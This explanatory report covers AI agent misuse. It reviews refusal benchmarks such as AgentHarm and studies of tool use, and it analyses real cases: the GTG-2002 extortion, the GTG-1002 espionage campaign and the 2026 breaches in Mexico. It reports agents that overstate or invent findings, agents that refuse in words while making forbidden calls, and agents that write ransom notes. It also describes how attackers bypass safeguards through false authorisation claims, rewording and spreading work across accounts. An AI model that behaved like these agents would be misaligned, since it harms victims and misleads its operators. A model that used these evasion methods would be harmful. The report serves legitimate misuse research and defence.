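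A provider could narrow the rule by also checking which tools the model can use. A destructive goal deserves more scrutiny in an unattended agent that runs code than in a request for a short story, which can produce only text. This would spare most novelists, but not a game designer whose villain uses tools or a researcher who tests agents. Instead of blocking the request, the provider could have a person review the session, which would disrupt honest users less but expose their work to a stranger, as happened to AI Dungeon's players. Neither approach would catch an attacker who describes a break-in as routine maintenance. For that, the provider has to judge what the agent is doing, and often who owns the computers it is acting on.

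## Tests of harmful tasks given to agents, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, researchers gave agents harmful tasks whose steps a program could check, and ran the same tasks on many models. ChaosGPT had run only once, with larger goals that nobody could score. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses it when it has tools, and how much a wrapper adds to what the model can do.

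### AgentHarm

Earlier tests of refusal mostly covered text and code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious requests, describes RMCBench, a 2024 collection of 473 requests for harmful code. Its makers tested eleven models, which refused 28.7 percent of the requests. Models that complied only wrote code, which someone still had to run.

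In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) asked models to carry out harmful tasks themselves. The benchmark has 110 tasks, ten in each of eleven categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and expands them to 440 by varying how much detail and help the request gives. Each task requires two to eight tools. In one, the agent must search the dark web for someone who makes fake passports, open the seller's page and email an order.

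The tools are short programs that return prepared answers and affect nothing outside the test. For example, the search tool for the passport task returns two invented sites for any query containing the word "passport". Every harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For the passport task, the agent finds the British consular website and sends an email to report a lost passport. If a model does well on the harmless tasks, incompetence can't explain a poor result on the harmful ones.

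A program determines most of the score by checking conditions that people wrote in advance, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A second model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email really orders a passport. Runs can earn partial credit, and the harm score is the average across runs. The researchers counted refusals separately.

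Many models complied with harmful requests. GPT-4o mini refused 22 percent of the harmful tasks and had a harm score of 62.5 percent. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1 percent and scored 82.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, refusing 85.2 percent and scoring 13.5 percent. The models almost never refused the harmless versions of these tasks.

Rewording a request could prevent many of these refusals. The researchers slightly adapted a general rewording that had worked on chatbots and used it on every task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell to 16.7 percent, and GPT-4o's fell from 48.9 to 13.6 percent, but Claude 3 Haiku refused slightly more often with the rewording than without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still complete jobs with several steps. On the tasks it didn't refuse, it scored 81.9 percent, almost the same as on the harmless tasks.

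Standing instructions also affected how often models refused. The default ones told each model to call all the tools it needed and not to ask follow-up questions, which may have made refusals rarer. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity, GPT-4o's refusals of the plain requests rose to 82.6 percent. Such an instruction is useful to a company that runs an agent for its staff or customers, but it does little against a hostile API customer, who writes the standing instructions and can leave it out.

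Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some of the tasks so that a model could answer them in chat. GPT-4o refused 72.7 percent of the chat requests but only 50 percent of the agent tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 95.5 and 88.6 percent. All four models they compared refused a larger share of the chat requests, but these were similar to the agent tasks, not identical, so some of the difference may have come from their content.

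### The same request with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues matched their requests more closely. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request came in a chat version without tools, a normal version with tools, and a version with tools and extra pressure on the model. The tools could, for example, place a trade, retrieve a patient's record or change a grade. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it left out a required approval. The models wrote the calls, but nothing executed them.

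The table breaks down the main result by model, using the normal version with tools. The last column covers only requests that a model refused in chat, so a model can't get a good figure there just by refusing often.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, share with an unsafe call when tools were available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
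| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, but when given tools it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289. Llama refused at almost the same rate in chat and did far better with tools, so providers can infer little about a model's safety as an agent from its refusals in chat. Command-R's low figure is misleading because it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used its tools on just 40 percent of harmless requests.

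Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could come from the tools or from more direct wording. The chat versions never mentioned tools, whereas the tool versions told the model to use particular ones. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these explanations by running AgentHarm's tasks in several forms. Models refused less often once they had the tools, and even less often when the task called for a tool action. The change inside the models began when the tools appeared, before any instruction to use them. Tools therefore seem to weaken refusals even without more direct wording.

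Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside their models. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with harmful requests in chat, and it was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. In all five, a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the pattern to its chat level prevented 13 to 34 percent of unsafe calls in four models and 90 percent in Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. In Mistral and Llama, strengthening it enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90 percent of harmless ones. A provider might use the pattern to flag risky requests, but strengthening it would block too many harmless calls for the product to be useful.

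Those five models are weaker than the best ones providers sell. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six stronger models in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models were given simulated tools in six fields, from pharmaceuticals to employment, and the tests produced 17,420 usable runs. With neutral standing instructions, Claude avoided every forbidden call in 80 percent of the harmful runs, while GPT-5.2 and the other four models did so in 21 to 33 percent.

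Claude did better mostly because it used no tools in 74 percent of those runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was safe in only 11 to 24 percent. This makes Claude look less discerning, but for preventing misuse it hardly matters why Claude made no call. It would matter if Claude also avoided tools on legitimate requests. Claude triggered none of the forbidden-call rules in 648 harmless control runs, but that result doesn't measure how many of those tasks it completed.

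Cartagena and Teixeira also found models refusing in words while making the forbidden call. GPT-5.2 did this in 21 percent of harmful runs under neutral instructions. When the standing instructions encouraged tool use, 79 percent of its written refusals came with a forbidden call. In some of these cases, the model may have decided to refuse only after making the call. The researchers scored the model's final message, so a model that opened a file, saw private data and then declined to pass it on would count as contradicting itself. Such a refusal can still protect the data if the agent runs inside a company's system and the user sees only its answer, but it comes too late if the call sends money.

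A standing instruction to check that each action was authorised raised GPT-5.2's share of safe runs from 31 to 73 percent. Blocking forbidden calls in the wrapper didn't noticeably reduce how often models attempted them, but it did reduce how much private data reached the final answer. Someone who runs their own wrapper can remove both safeguards.

A model can produce harmful responses without calling a tool. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small downloadable models 296 harmful requests, along with a web page address and a tool for reading the page. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 8 percent of the requests, the lowest rate of the seven, so a test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it as the safest. But it often answered from memory instead, and 67 percent of all its responses were harmful.

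Nawal and colleagues then replaced parts of each request with neutral wording. Replacing the requested action changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the level of detail. These effects ranked in the same order in three commercial models. They also trained some models to refuse in plain text. In the models that still used tools normally for harmless requests, this training reduced unsafe calls but did not eliminate them, so safety training in chat carries over only partly to tool use.

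In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models directly and inside three wrappers, and scored 60,112 answers to questions that tested bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. Two of the wrappers changed the measured safety by less than two percentage points. The third split up questions and gave the pieces to separate copies of the model, and it lowered the score by 7.3 points, largely because most of the copies never saw the multiple-choice options. The study shows that a wrapper needn't make a model worse in general. It doesn't contradict the results above, because none of the questions asked for a harmful action and so they didn't test whether a model will refuse to misuse a tool.

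Gringras also found that counting refusals by searching for set phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) used this method for a newer set of AgentHarm results, so its exact refusal rates are doubtful. It reports rates of 84.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 95.5 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, while some other models refused almost nothing. The gap between the strictest and most compliant models is too large for the scoring to explain easily.

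### Wording and situation in security work

AgentHarm deliberately excludes dual-use tasks and uses plainly malicious requests. Security work is full of dual-use tasks, so an agent would need to learn something about its target to judge a request. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models did this. They told agents to look for security flaws in websites connected with government, healthcare, power grids or transport. All the models ran inside Codex with approvals switched off.

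In the easiest setting, the target was a bare practice page. When Jones and colleagues served it under a real organisation's web address, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max refused every time, although nothing real was at risk and an agent that examined the page could have seen that it was a dummy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cited the address as evidence that the website was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 13 percent of the time, which the researchers attribute to a general reluctance to refuse rather than better judgement.

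In a harder setting, the researchers placed practice flaws among the pages of real websites and worded the request differently. Six of the eight models now refused at most 5 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from refusing every request to refusing none, even though the targets were more realistic. The researchers wanted agents to examine their surroundings and then refuse, but this happened in only 18 of 800 runs. That count excludes refusals made without first examining the site. GPT-5.2 refused in 62 of its 100 runs, but it had examined the site first in only 13 of them.

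The models often recognised real websites. In the hardest setting, agents worked with unmodified public sites, and the researchers afterwards asked the models what the first page they had fetched appeared to be. Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as part of a real site 95 percent of the time, yet it had refused none of the tasks. Going ahead is easier to justify here than it would be for a break-in, because these tasks asked only for an assessment and a plan. Still, 69 percent of the models' later explanations mentioned a defensive purpose that the request had not stated.

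Jones and colleagues propose that agents inspect a target before deciding whether to test it. Agents would always refuse to test government, healthcare, power and transport systems, always agree to test obvious practice targets, and judge everything else by context. The first rule would be clear, but it would also block legitimate tests, because hospitals and power companies pay people to test their defences and have more reason than most to do it. The second rule only works if an agent can reliably recognise a practice target, and the researchers found that every model could get this wrong when the request misdescribed the target.

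Agents also miss harm that the request doesn't mention. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would, by giving them harmless-sounding instructions in harmful situations. Models running inside agent wrappers went ahead without an explicit refusal on about 95 percent or more of tasks, however well their makers had trained the underlying model to be safe. This measure can overstate how often agents proceed on a single attempt, because a task counts if the agent proceeded in any of three attempts.

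*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of wording more carefully, using accidental harm and newer models. In one task, a user asks an agent to book a spa session for a client. One screen shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid hot water, and another shows that the session is in a hot tub. General-purpose downloadable models and several leading models from Chinese companies completed the harmful action in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs. When a single sentence in the user's instruction stated the danger and the screens stayed the same, the range fell to between 1.1 and 22 percent.

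Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol did much better. Even without the sentence, they caused harm in no more than 3.6 percent of runs. This was partly because they left some work unfinished, including on harmless versions of the tasks. But GPT-6.1-sol at its low effort setting completed 83.6 percent of the harmless tasks while causing harm in 3.6 percent of the others, so the newest models can consider more than the request. This is an improvement over the older models that Jones and colleagues tested, at least for accidents. Every screen in *SEAM* is truthful, whereas a malicious user can alter what the wrapper shows the model.

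### What a wrapper adds

A model without a wrapper only produces text, so its success at a break-in would depend on the person typing the commands. Testing the same model in several wrappers, including a very simple one, is a fairer way to measure a wrapper's value.

Early comparisons on programming tasks found large differences between wrappers. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 33.6 percent of tasks in one wrapper and 53.6 percent in another. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2 to 77.6 percent, with a minimal wrapper at 76.8 percent. These figures don't measure hacking, though programming skill carries over to it to some extent.

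*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports a May 2026 test on 33 security challenges from Cybench, each of which requires breaking into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string. With the model held fixed, the best single wrapper solved 15 challenges, four wrappers solved 17 between them, and a system that let different wrappers share their findings solved 19. The gain from 15 to 19 is small, and some of it may come from having more attempts, because running one good wrapper several times would probably solve a few more challenges too.

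Recent studies of other kinds of tasks have reached different conclusions about whether wrappers still matter. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a controlled comparison of wrappers on general assistant tasks. The choice of wrapper changed one Claude Opus model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points on the harder questions. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their wrappers, but the strongest Anthropic model in the study gained the most from the more structured ones.

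*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3 percent of the variation in success on 642 programming tasks to the wrapper, compared with 2.7 percent to the model and 32 percent to the task. The wrapper had more effect on token use. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one wrapper and 2.6 million in another.

These results are compatible if Starace's wrappers differed from one another more than the programming wrappers did. Starace's wrappers organised the work in distinct ways, for example by dividing it among several agents. Programming wrappers mostly let the model read files and run commands, and a model that can do that may need little else. In *RIFT* (2026), for example, GPT-6 Astra had to rebuild interactive simulated worlds in code, and its performance didn't collapse in a minimal wrapper whose only tool ran commands.

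Hacking is closer to programming than to the general questions Starace used, so an offender with a strong model probably gets most of the gain from a loop and a command line, and only a little more from an elaborate wrapper. If so, a provider would achieve little by blocking one notorious hacking wrapper, because the wrapper's users could switch to an ordinary coding agent. The security evidence for this is thin, though, since it covers only 33 challenges and one model that is far from the strongest available.

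### Simulated tools and real offenders

AgentHarm describes its tasks as proxies for harm. The simulated tools make them easier than real crimes. A real search for a forger could turn up a swindler or an undercover police officer, and the order would still need payment and delivery. Simulated break-ins are also easier because often nobody is watching the network. A high harm score therefore means that a model was willing and able to follow the steps, but doesn't measure the chance that a crime would succeed.

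In other respects the tests make misuse look harder than it is. The user in AgentHarm states a criminal purpose and sends one message, while real offenders don't have to state their purpose and can try again after a refusal. When Andriushchenko and colleagues made five attempts at each reworded task and kept the best, GPT-4o's harm score rose from an average of 70.7 percent to 83.7 percent.

An offender may also know things that the test withholds from the agent. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests attacks on web applications with several levels of hints. GPT-5.5 running in Codex succeeded in 19 percent of single attempts without hints and 36 percent when the request named the vulnerable pages. A skilled attacker who has already found those pages can supply that hint. A test without hints comes closer to measuring what a beginner could do, although a beginner can also look up information.

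Once a set of tasks is published, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept 30 percent of theirs private for this reason. Their first results also show that scores can depend heavily on which tasks are in the set, so a difference of a few points between two models on such a test means very little. Claude 3 Opus refused 85.2 percent of the public test tasks but 66.7 percent of the private ones, even though both sets were new. GPT-4o refused about 49 percent of each.

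Published refusal rates can also combine the model's own refusals with the provider's automatic blocking. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two. On one set of 97 harmful prompts, the provider's classifier stopped 18.6 percent of those sent to Claude Opus 5 before the model finished answering. An offender is blocked either way, but the distinction matters to the provider because it can adjust a classifier within days, whereas changing what a model refuses requires retraining.

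Blocking one request may not end the attempt. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find flaws in mobile apps, the provider's blocks interrupted 66 runs by two Claude Code agents. The agents sometimes carried on after a block, and 11 of the interrupted runs still ended in a successful attack. Nobody in the test reviewed or closed the account, though a provider might have done so after repeated blocks.

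These tests also evaluate each model separately, but offenders can choose which model to use. If one provider's model refuses 95 percent of harmful tasks and another's refuses almost none, their average refusal rate is a poor measure of how much harm the two will enable together.

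## The first large extortion and espionage cases, 2025

For more than a year after ChaosGPT, the offenders that providers reported catching used models mostly for routine tasks. In February 2024 OpenAI closed the accounts of five groups linked to governments, two to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that the groups translated papers, looked up public information, fixed coding errors and wrote simple scripts. Some drafted text for phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered such groups only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from publicly available tools that don't use AI.

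OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) found that propagandists had not significantly increased their audiences by using its services. By October 2025 the company had reported more than 40 networks, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) still found that offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

OpenAI's full report of the same title (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used several ChatGPT accounts. The model refused direct requests for malicious code, so the developer asked for components that also have ordinary uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and tries to judge patterns of behaviour instead of single exchanges. It has good reason to be careful, because it estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three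 times as often as to run them. A filter that blocked anything resembling a scam would therefore mostly stop potential victims.

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these offenders new abilities. But it couldn't verify what they did with the output, so it could not reliably measure how much faster they worked or how many more people they harmed. By the time OpenAI published its October report, Anthropic had already disclosed a case in which the model did far more than supply code.

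### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a case, labelled GTG-2002, in which a criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code looked for vulnerable organisations, helped break into their networks, and copied and sorted their data. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with a deadline of two or three days.

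Anthropic considered the case new because the agent also made decisions. It helped choose which data to take, read stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote a separate ransom note for each victim. The criminal had put preferred methods in a file of standing instructions, along with a false claim that the work was authorised security testing.

That claim could explain a break-in, but not a demand for Bitcoin. Someone might still have an honest reason to request a ransom note, such as a company staff exercise, and Anthropic's own investigators wrote simulated notes to illustrate their findings. A note that threatens a real organisation with data the agent has just copied from its network is much harder to excuse. Claude wrote such notes anyway, so this case was partly a failure to refuse, and not only a dual-use problem.

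The routine automatic checks also missed the criminal, whom Anthropic's investigators found by searching for suspicious activity themselves, a practice the company calls ad hoc threat hunting. The company banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, added another detection method and shared technical details with partners and the authorities.

Anthropic's full report describes the 17 organisations as "potentially" affected, and its shorter summary says the criminal "targeted" them. Neither gives the number of confirmed break-ins or says whether anyone paid.

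Anthropic's account of the agent's independence also changed. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. In November, after a more automated case, Anthropic wrote that people had still been very much in the loop in the earlier operation. Both statements can be true if the agent took part in every stage while a person directed it, but they show why claims of autonomy shouldn't be taken too literally.

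The August report also describes people using Claude for work they apparently couldn't do themselves. A seller in Britain offered ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believes this person couldn't have written the encryption without Claude. North Korean workers used the model to get and keep programming jobs at American companies under false identities, and about 80 percent of their use looked like everyday work for an employer. Both schemes were familiar, but if Anthropic judged these people's skills correctly, the model did more than speed up work they already knew how to do. Anthropic inferred their skills mainly from their requests, and a skilled person who delegates everything may make many of the same requests.

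In October 2024, North Korean hackers created four accounts, and Anthropic's automatic checks banned two of them before the group sent any prompts. The group abandoned the other two. The hackers had used internet addresses and domains that other researchers had already linked to them. By contrast, a Chinese group used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases before threat hunters found it. Providers can stop known offenders at sign-up far more easily than they can recognise new ones from their requests.

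### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

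The group had built its own program around Claude Code. The program divided each attack into tasks, assigned them to sub-agents and tracked progress across sessions lasting several days. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that an operator would enter a target and click a button to start. The agent then worked until it needed a decision. The times in the table come from two examples that Anthropic gives.

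| Stage | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Surveying and breaking in | Examined several targets at once, looked for weaknesses and tested them (1 to 4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Moving through a network | Worked out which stolen logins opened which systems | Authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
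| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value to a spy (2 to 6 hours) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Wrote up each stage | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. In its public summary of the campaign (2025), the company says that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack.

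The agent also slowed the operators down by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A provider can hardly rely on these errors as a safeguard, though, since honest customers want them fixed.

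Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described under oath at a hearing in December how Anthropic detected the campaign (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, an automatic system raised an alert and people began to investigate. They spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent and banned accounts as they found them. Anthropic also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

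The company's safeguards ended the campaign, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Afterwards the company improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also started researching how to investigate attacks spread over many accounts, and shared its findings with other AI companies.

### Harmless-looking parts

The operators falsely claimed to be doing defensive security testing and split the work into requests that each looked ordinary. A safeguard that checks one request at a time has to either allow such requests or block the many honest people who send them.

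Suppose a provider has 10,000 honest security testers for every attacker, and one kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a tester. If an account sends one such request, the odds that it belongs to an attacker rise from 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 5,000. Blocking such requests would stop about 5,000 honest testers for each attacker. If the account sends ten of these requests, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds rise to about 1 to 10. After twenty, they are about 100 to 1. But an attacker who spreads the twenty requests over twenty accounts keeps the odds for each account at about 1 to 5,000.

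Graham testified that GTG-1002 used a network of many accounts, each running separate instances of the model on parts of the attacks, and hid where its traffic came from. Even a monitor that evaluated whole sessions would have missed the connection between accounts.

Real requests also aren't independent. A tester hired to break into a company's network may send much the same series of requests as a spy, in which case a longer series adds little evidence. Attempts on dozens of unrelated organisations by accounts that hide their connection are stronger evidence of misuse, though a large security firm may also test many clients at once.

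At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. He suggested that a request for help finding vulnerabilities in one's own systems should raise an instant flag, because the person might want to exploit them. This rule is reasonable if a flag only adds to what the provider knows about an account, but it would also stop legitimate tests if a flag blocks the request.

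### What outsiders could check

Security researchers soon complained that they couldn't verify Anthropic's account. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Companies that investigate intrusions usually publish them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on and described only off-the-shelf methods that existing defences could detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had agreements with it.

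Private sharing may well have helped those organisations, but it didn't help smaller companies outside the agreements, and the public had to rely on Anthropic's account. A security specialist who writes as djnn argued in an article by The Stack that little of the report could be verified and that it didn't explain how a defender would recognise an AI agent on a network.

An espionage case from the previous month had better public evidence. The security firm Volexity studied a group it calls UTA0388 from the victims' side and published indicators. It inferred, partly from the group's senseless decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns, that the group used language models. OpenAI independently found ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with the group's, and someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address behind at least one of them. Evidence from the victims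 and the provider therefore supported the same conclusion, whereas the public has only the provider's evidence for GTG-1002.

*Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the widely used attack catalogue MITRE ATT&CK, describes the group as likely connected to China, but it relies on Anthropic's report and so isn't independent confirmation.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its competitors, and Meta, which had released models for anyone to download, had an interest too. Neither interest is evidence about whether the break-ins happened. The core of Anthropic's account is probably true, because the company had something to lose by disclosing that spies had used its product for up to two weeks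 before it noticed, and because Graham repeated the main claims under oath. The details are harder to trust.

To support its attribution to China, Anthropic cites technical evidence, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and operators who kept office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose. The working hours alone prove little, since other countries share China's time zone and a careful group could imitate a Chinese work schedule.

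Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese spies would use a closely watched American model when they could have built something private. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to notice and publicise the attack. But a group seeking attention had little reason to hide its traffic and spread its work over many accounts. Graham's simpler explanation is that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

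### How much the agent did alone

Outside researchers disagreed most about the 80 to 90 percent figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found it hard to believe. She argued in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that attackers still struggle to link the stages of a complex attack without people checking the results, and that ordinary scripts could save similar amounts of work. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had stepped in.

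Much of the disagreement depends on what the percentage counts. Anthropic's full report applies it to "tactical" work, while its summary applies it to the whole campaign. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the program around Claude and that this was the hardest part of the system. A percentage that covers only the attacks leaves this work out. Including it would lower the agent's share, though by less with each new target, because the group could reuse the program.

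Anthropic's own examples fit its estimate fairly well. Even if the longest human review were paired with the shortest agent run, people would account for only about 14 percent of the time. However, a reviewer can't check much in ten minutes, and Anthropic also says the operators had to validate the agent's results carefully because it made errors. They may have done some of that checking on their own computers. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of activity on its own service, so the estimate could easily undercount human work done elsewhere.

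The speed of the requests is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests. The company originally wrote in its summary that the agent had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for someone typing each request by hand, but a simple program can also send several requests a second, so the rate doesn't show how much judgement the agent exercised.

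Graham also told Congress that the operators had used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team managed by one person. He called this a preliminary estimate and gave the 80 to 90 percent figure as an example of it, so the two figures probably reflect the same judgement rather than separate evidence.

It is therefore safer to call the attack "partly autonomous". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses almost those words, and an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations describes the attack as serious but not entirely autonomous. Klein told CyberScoop that it was neither fully automatic nor fully agentic.

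Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, thinks the sceptics focus on the wrong thing. He calls the attacks themselves trivial and is more worried that the AI largely coordinated them. Graham likewise conceded that GTG-1002 had used no fundamentally new techniques, much as OpenAI had found in its own cases. The two companies' findings differ less than they seem, because OpenAI mainly asked whether its models gave offenders new abilities, while Anthropic emphasised how much work one person could now do.

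Data theft harms an organisation just as much when the thief uses familiar methods, and a group that can attack 30 organisations with the staff it once needed for three can do much more damage. It is therefore not enough for a provider to look only for novel attack code. GTG-1002 would have passed such a check, since it relied mostly on publicly available security tools that honest testers use every day.

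## Misuse by lone operators and organised groups, 2026

GTG-1002 probably had a government behind it. In 2026 investigators found people without government backing who attacked governments and companies on a similar scale, including one who seems to have been a beginner. Outsiders could also check more of the evidence, because coding agents keep records of their sessions on the computers where they run, and several attackers left those records where other people could read them.

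### Nine Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one or more attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican federal and state agencies. The security company Gambit Security discovered the attack when it found conversations with Claude from the attack openly accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group, but Expert Insights and Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* describe a single operator. Logs may not be enough to tell which is right, because two people taking turns at one keyboard would leave much the same record as one.

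The operator used Claude for most of the hands-on work, and it generated and executed about 75 percent of the remote activity. Live Science reports that more than 1,000 prompts led to more than 5,000 commands. A separate program of 17,550 lines sent data from 305 internal servers to GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 reports. Gambit's chief strategy officer said the reports identified which internal systems to attack next and which logins to use. The operator then gave the reports to Claude.

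OpenAI received a stream of server data to summarise, which an honest IT department might also send. Anthropic received the commands and later the summaries, so it was better placed to recognise a break-in. Claude at times questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to build some tools, but the operator got past its safeguards in 40 minutes.

The 75 percent figure is better supported than Anthropic's estimate of how much GTG-1002's agent did alone, because Gambit had the attacker's own logs. But it measures activity without regard to importance, so a command that lists a folder may count as much as one that opens a tax database.

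The stolen data reportedly included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. The breach would be very serious even if the true number were much smaller.

Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Gambit had announced $61 million in funding a week earlier and had good reason to want publicity, but other security companies have since described similar activity. Trend Micro found two groups, one Spanish-speaking and one Portuguese-speaking, that used agents against governments and financial organisations in Latin America. The Spanish-speaking group may be the attacker Gambit described.

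The account bans may not have ended the campaign. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, appears to link Gambit's case to a group that was still setting up servers in June 2026.

### A beginner with 14 victims

Unlike the operator in Mexico, who may have been highly skilled, the one in OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* apparently was not. OALABS, a malware analysis group, heard from a friend after an intruder took over the friend's server to attack other targets. The intruder had installed Claude Code and Codex there, so the working folder the friend copied contained more than 1,000 complete agent sessions, which documented break-ins at at least 14 companies.

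Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who often typed only a few vague words and left the agent to find a weakness, write the attack code, run it and collect the data. He also gave away personal details by asking Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name and education, and later by confirming his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Ethiopia. They found no evidence that he made any money.

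Across all those sessions, the logs recorded nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex, or about one per 100 sessions. The attacker did almost all of his hacking through Claude, so Codex's lower count doesn't show that it is more permissive. He falsely presented the work as authorised testing, and when blocked, he usually reworded the request and continued. The OALABS researchers also triggered several Claude blocks while building a tool to read his logs. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with a safeguard that reacts more reliably to crime-related wording than to actual criminal activity.

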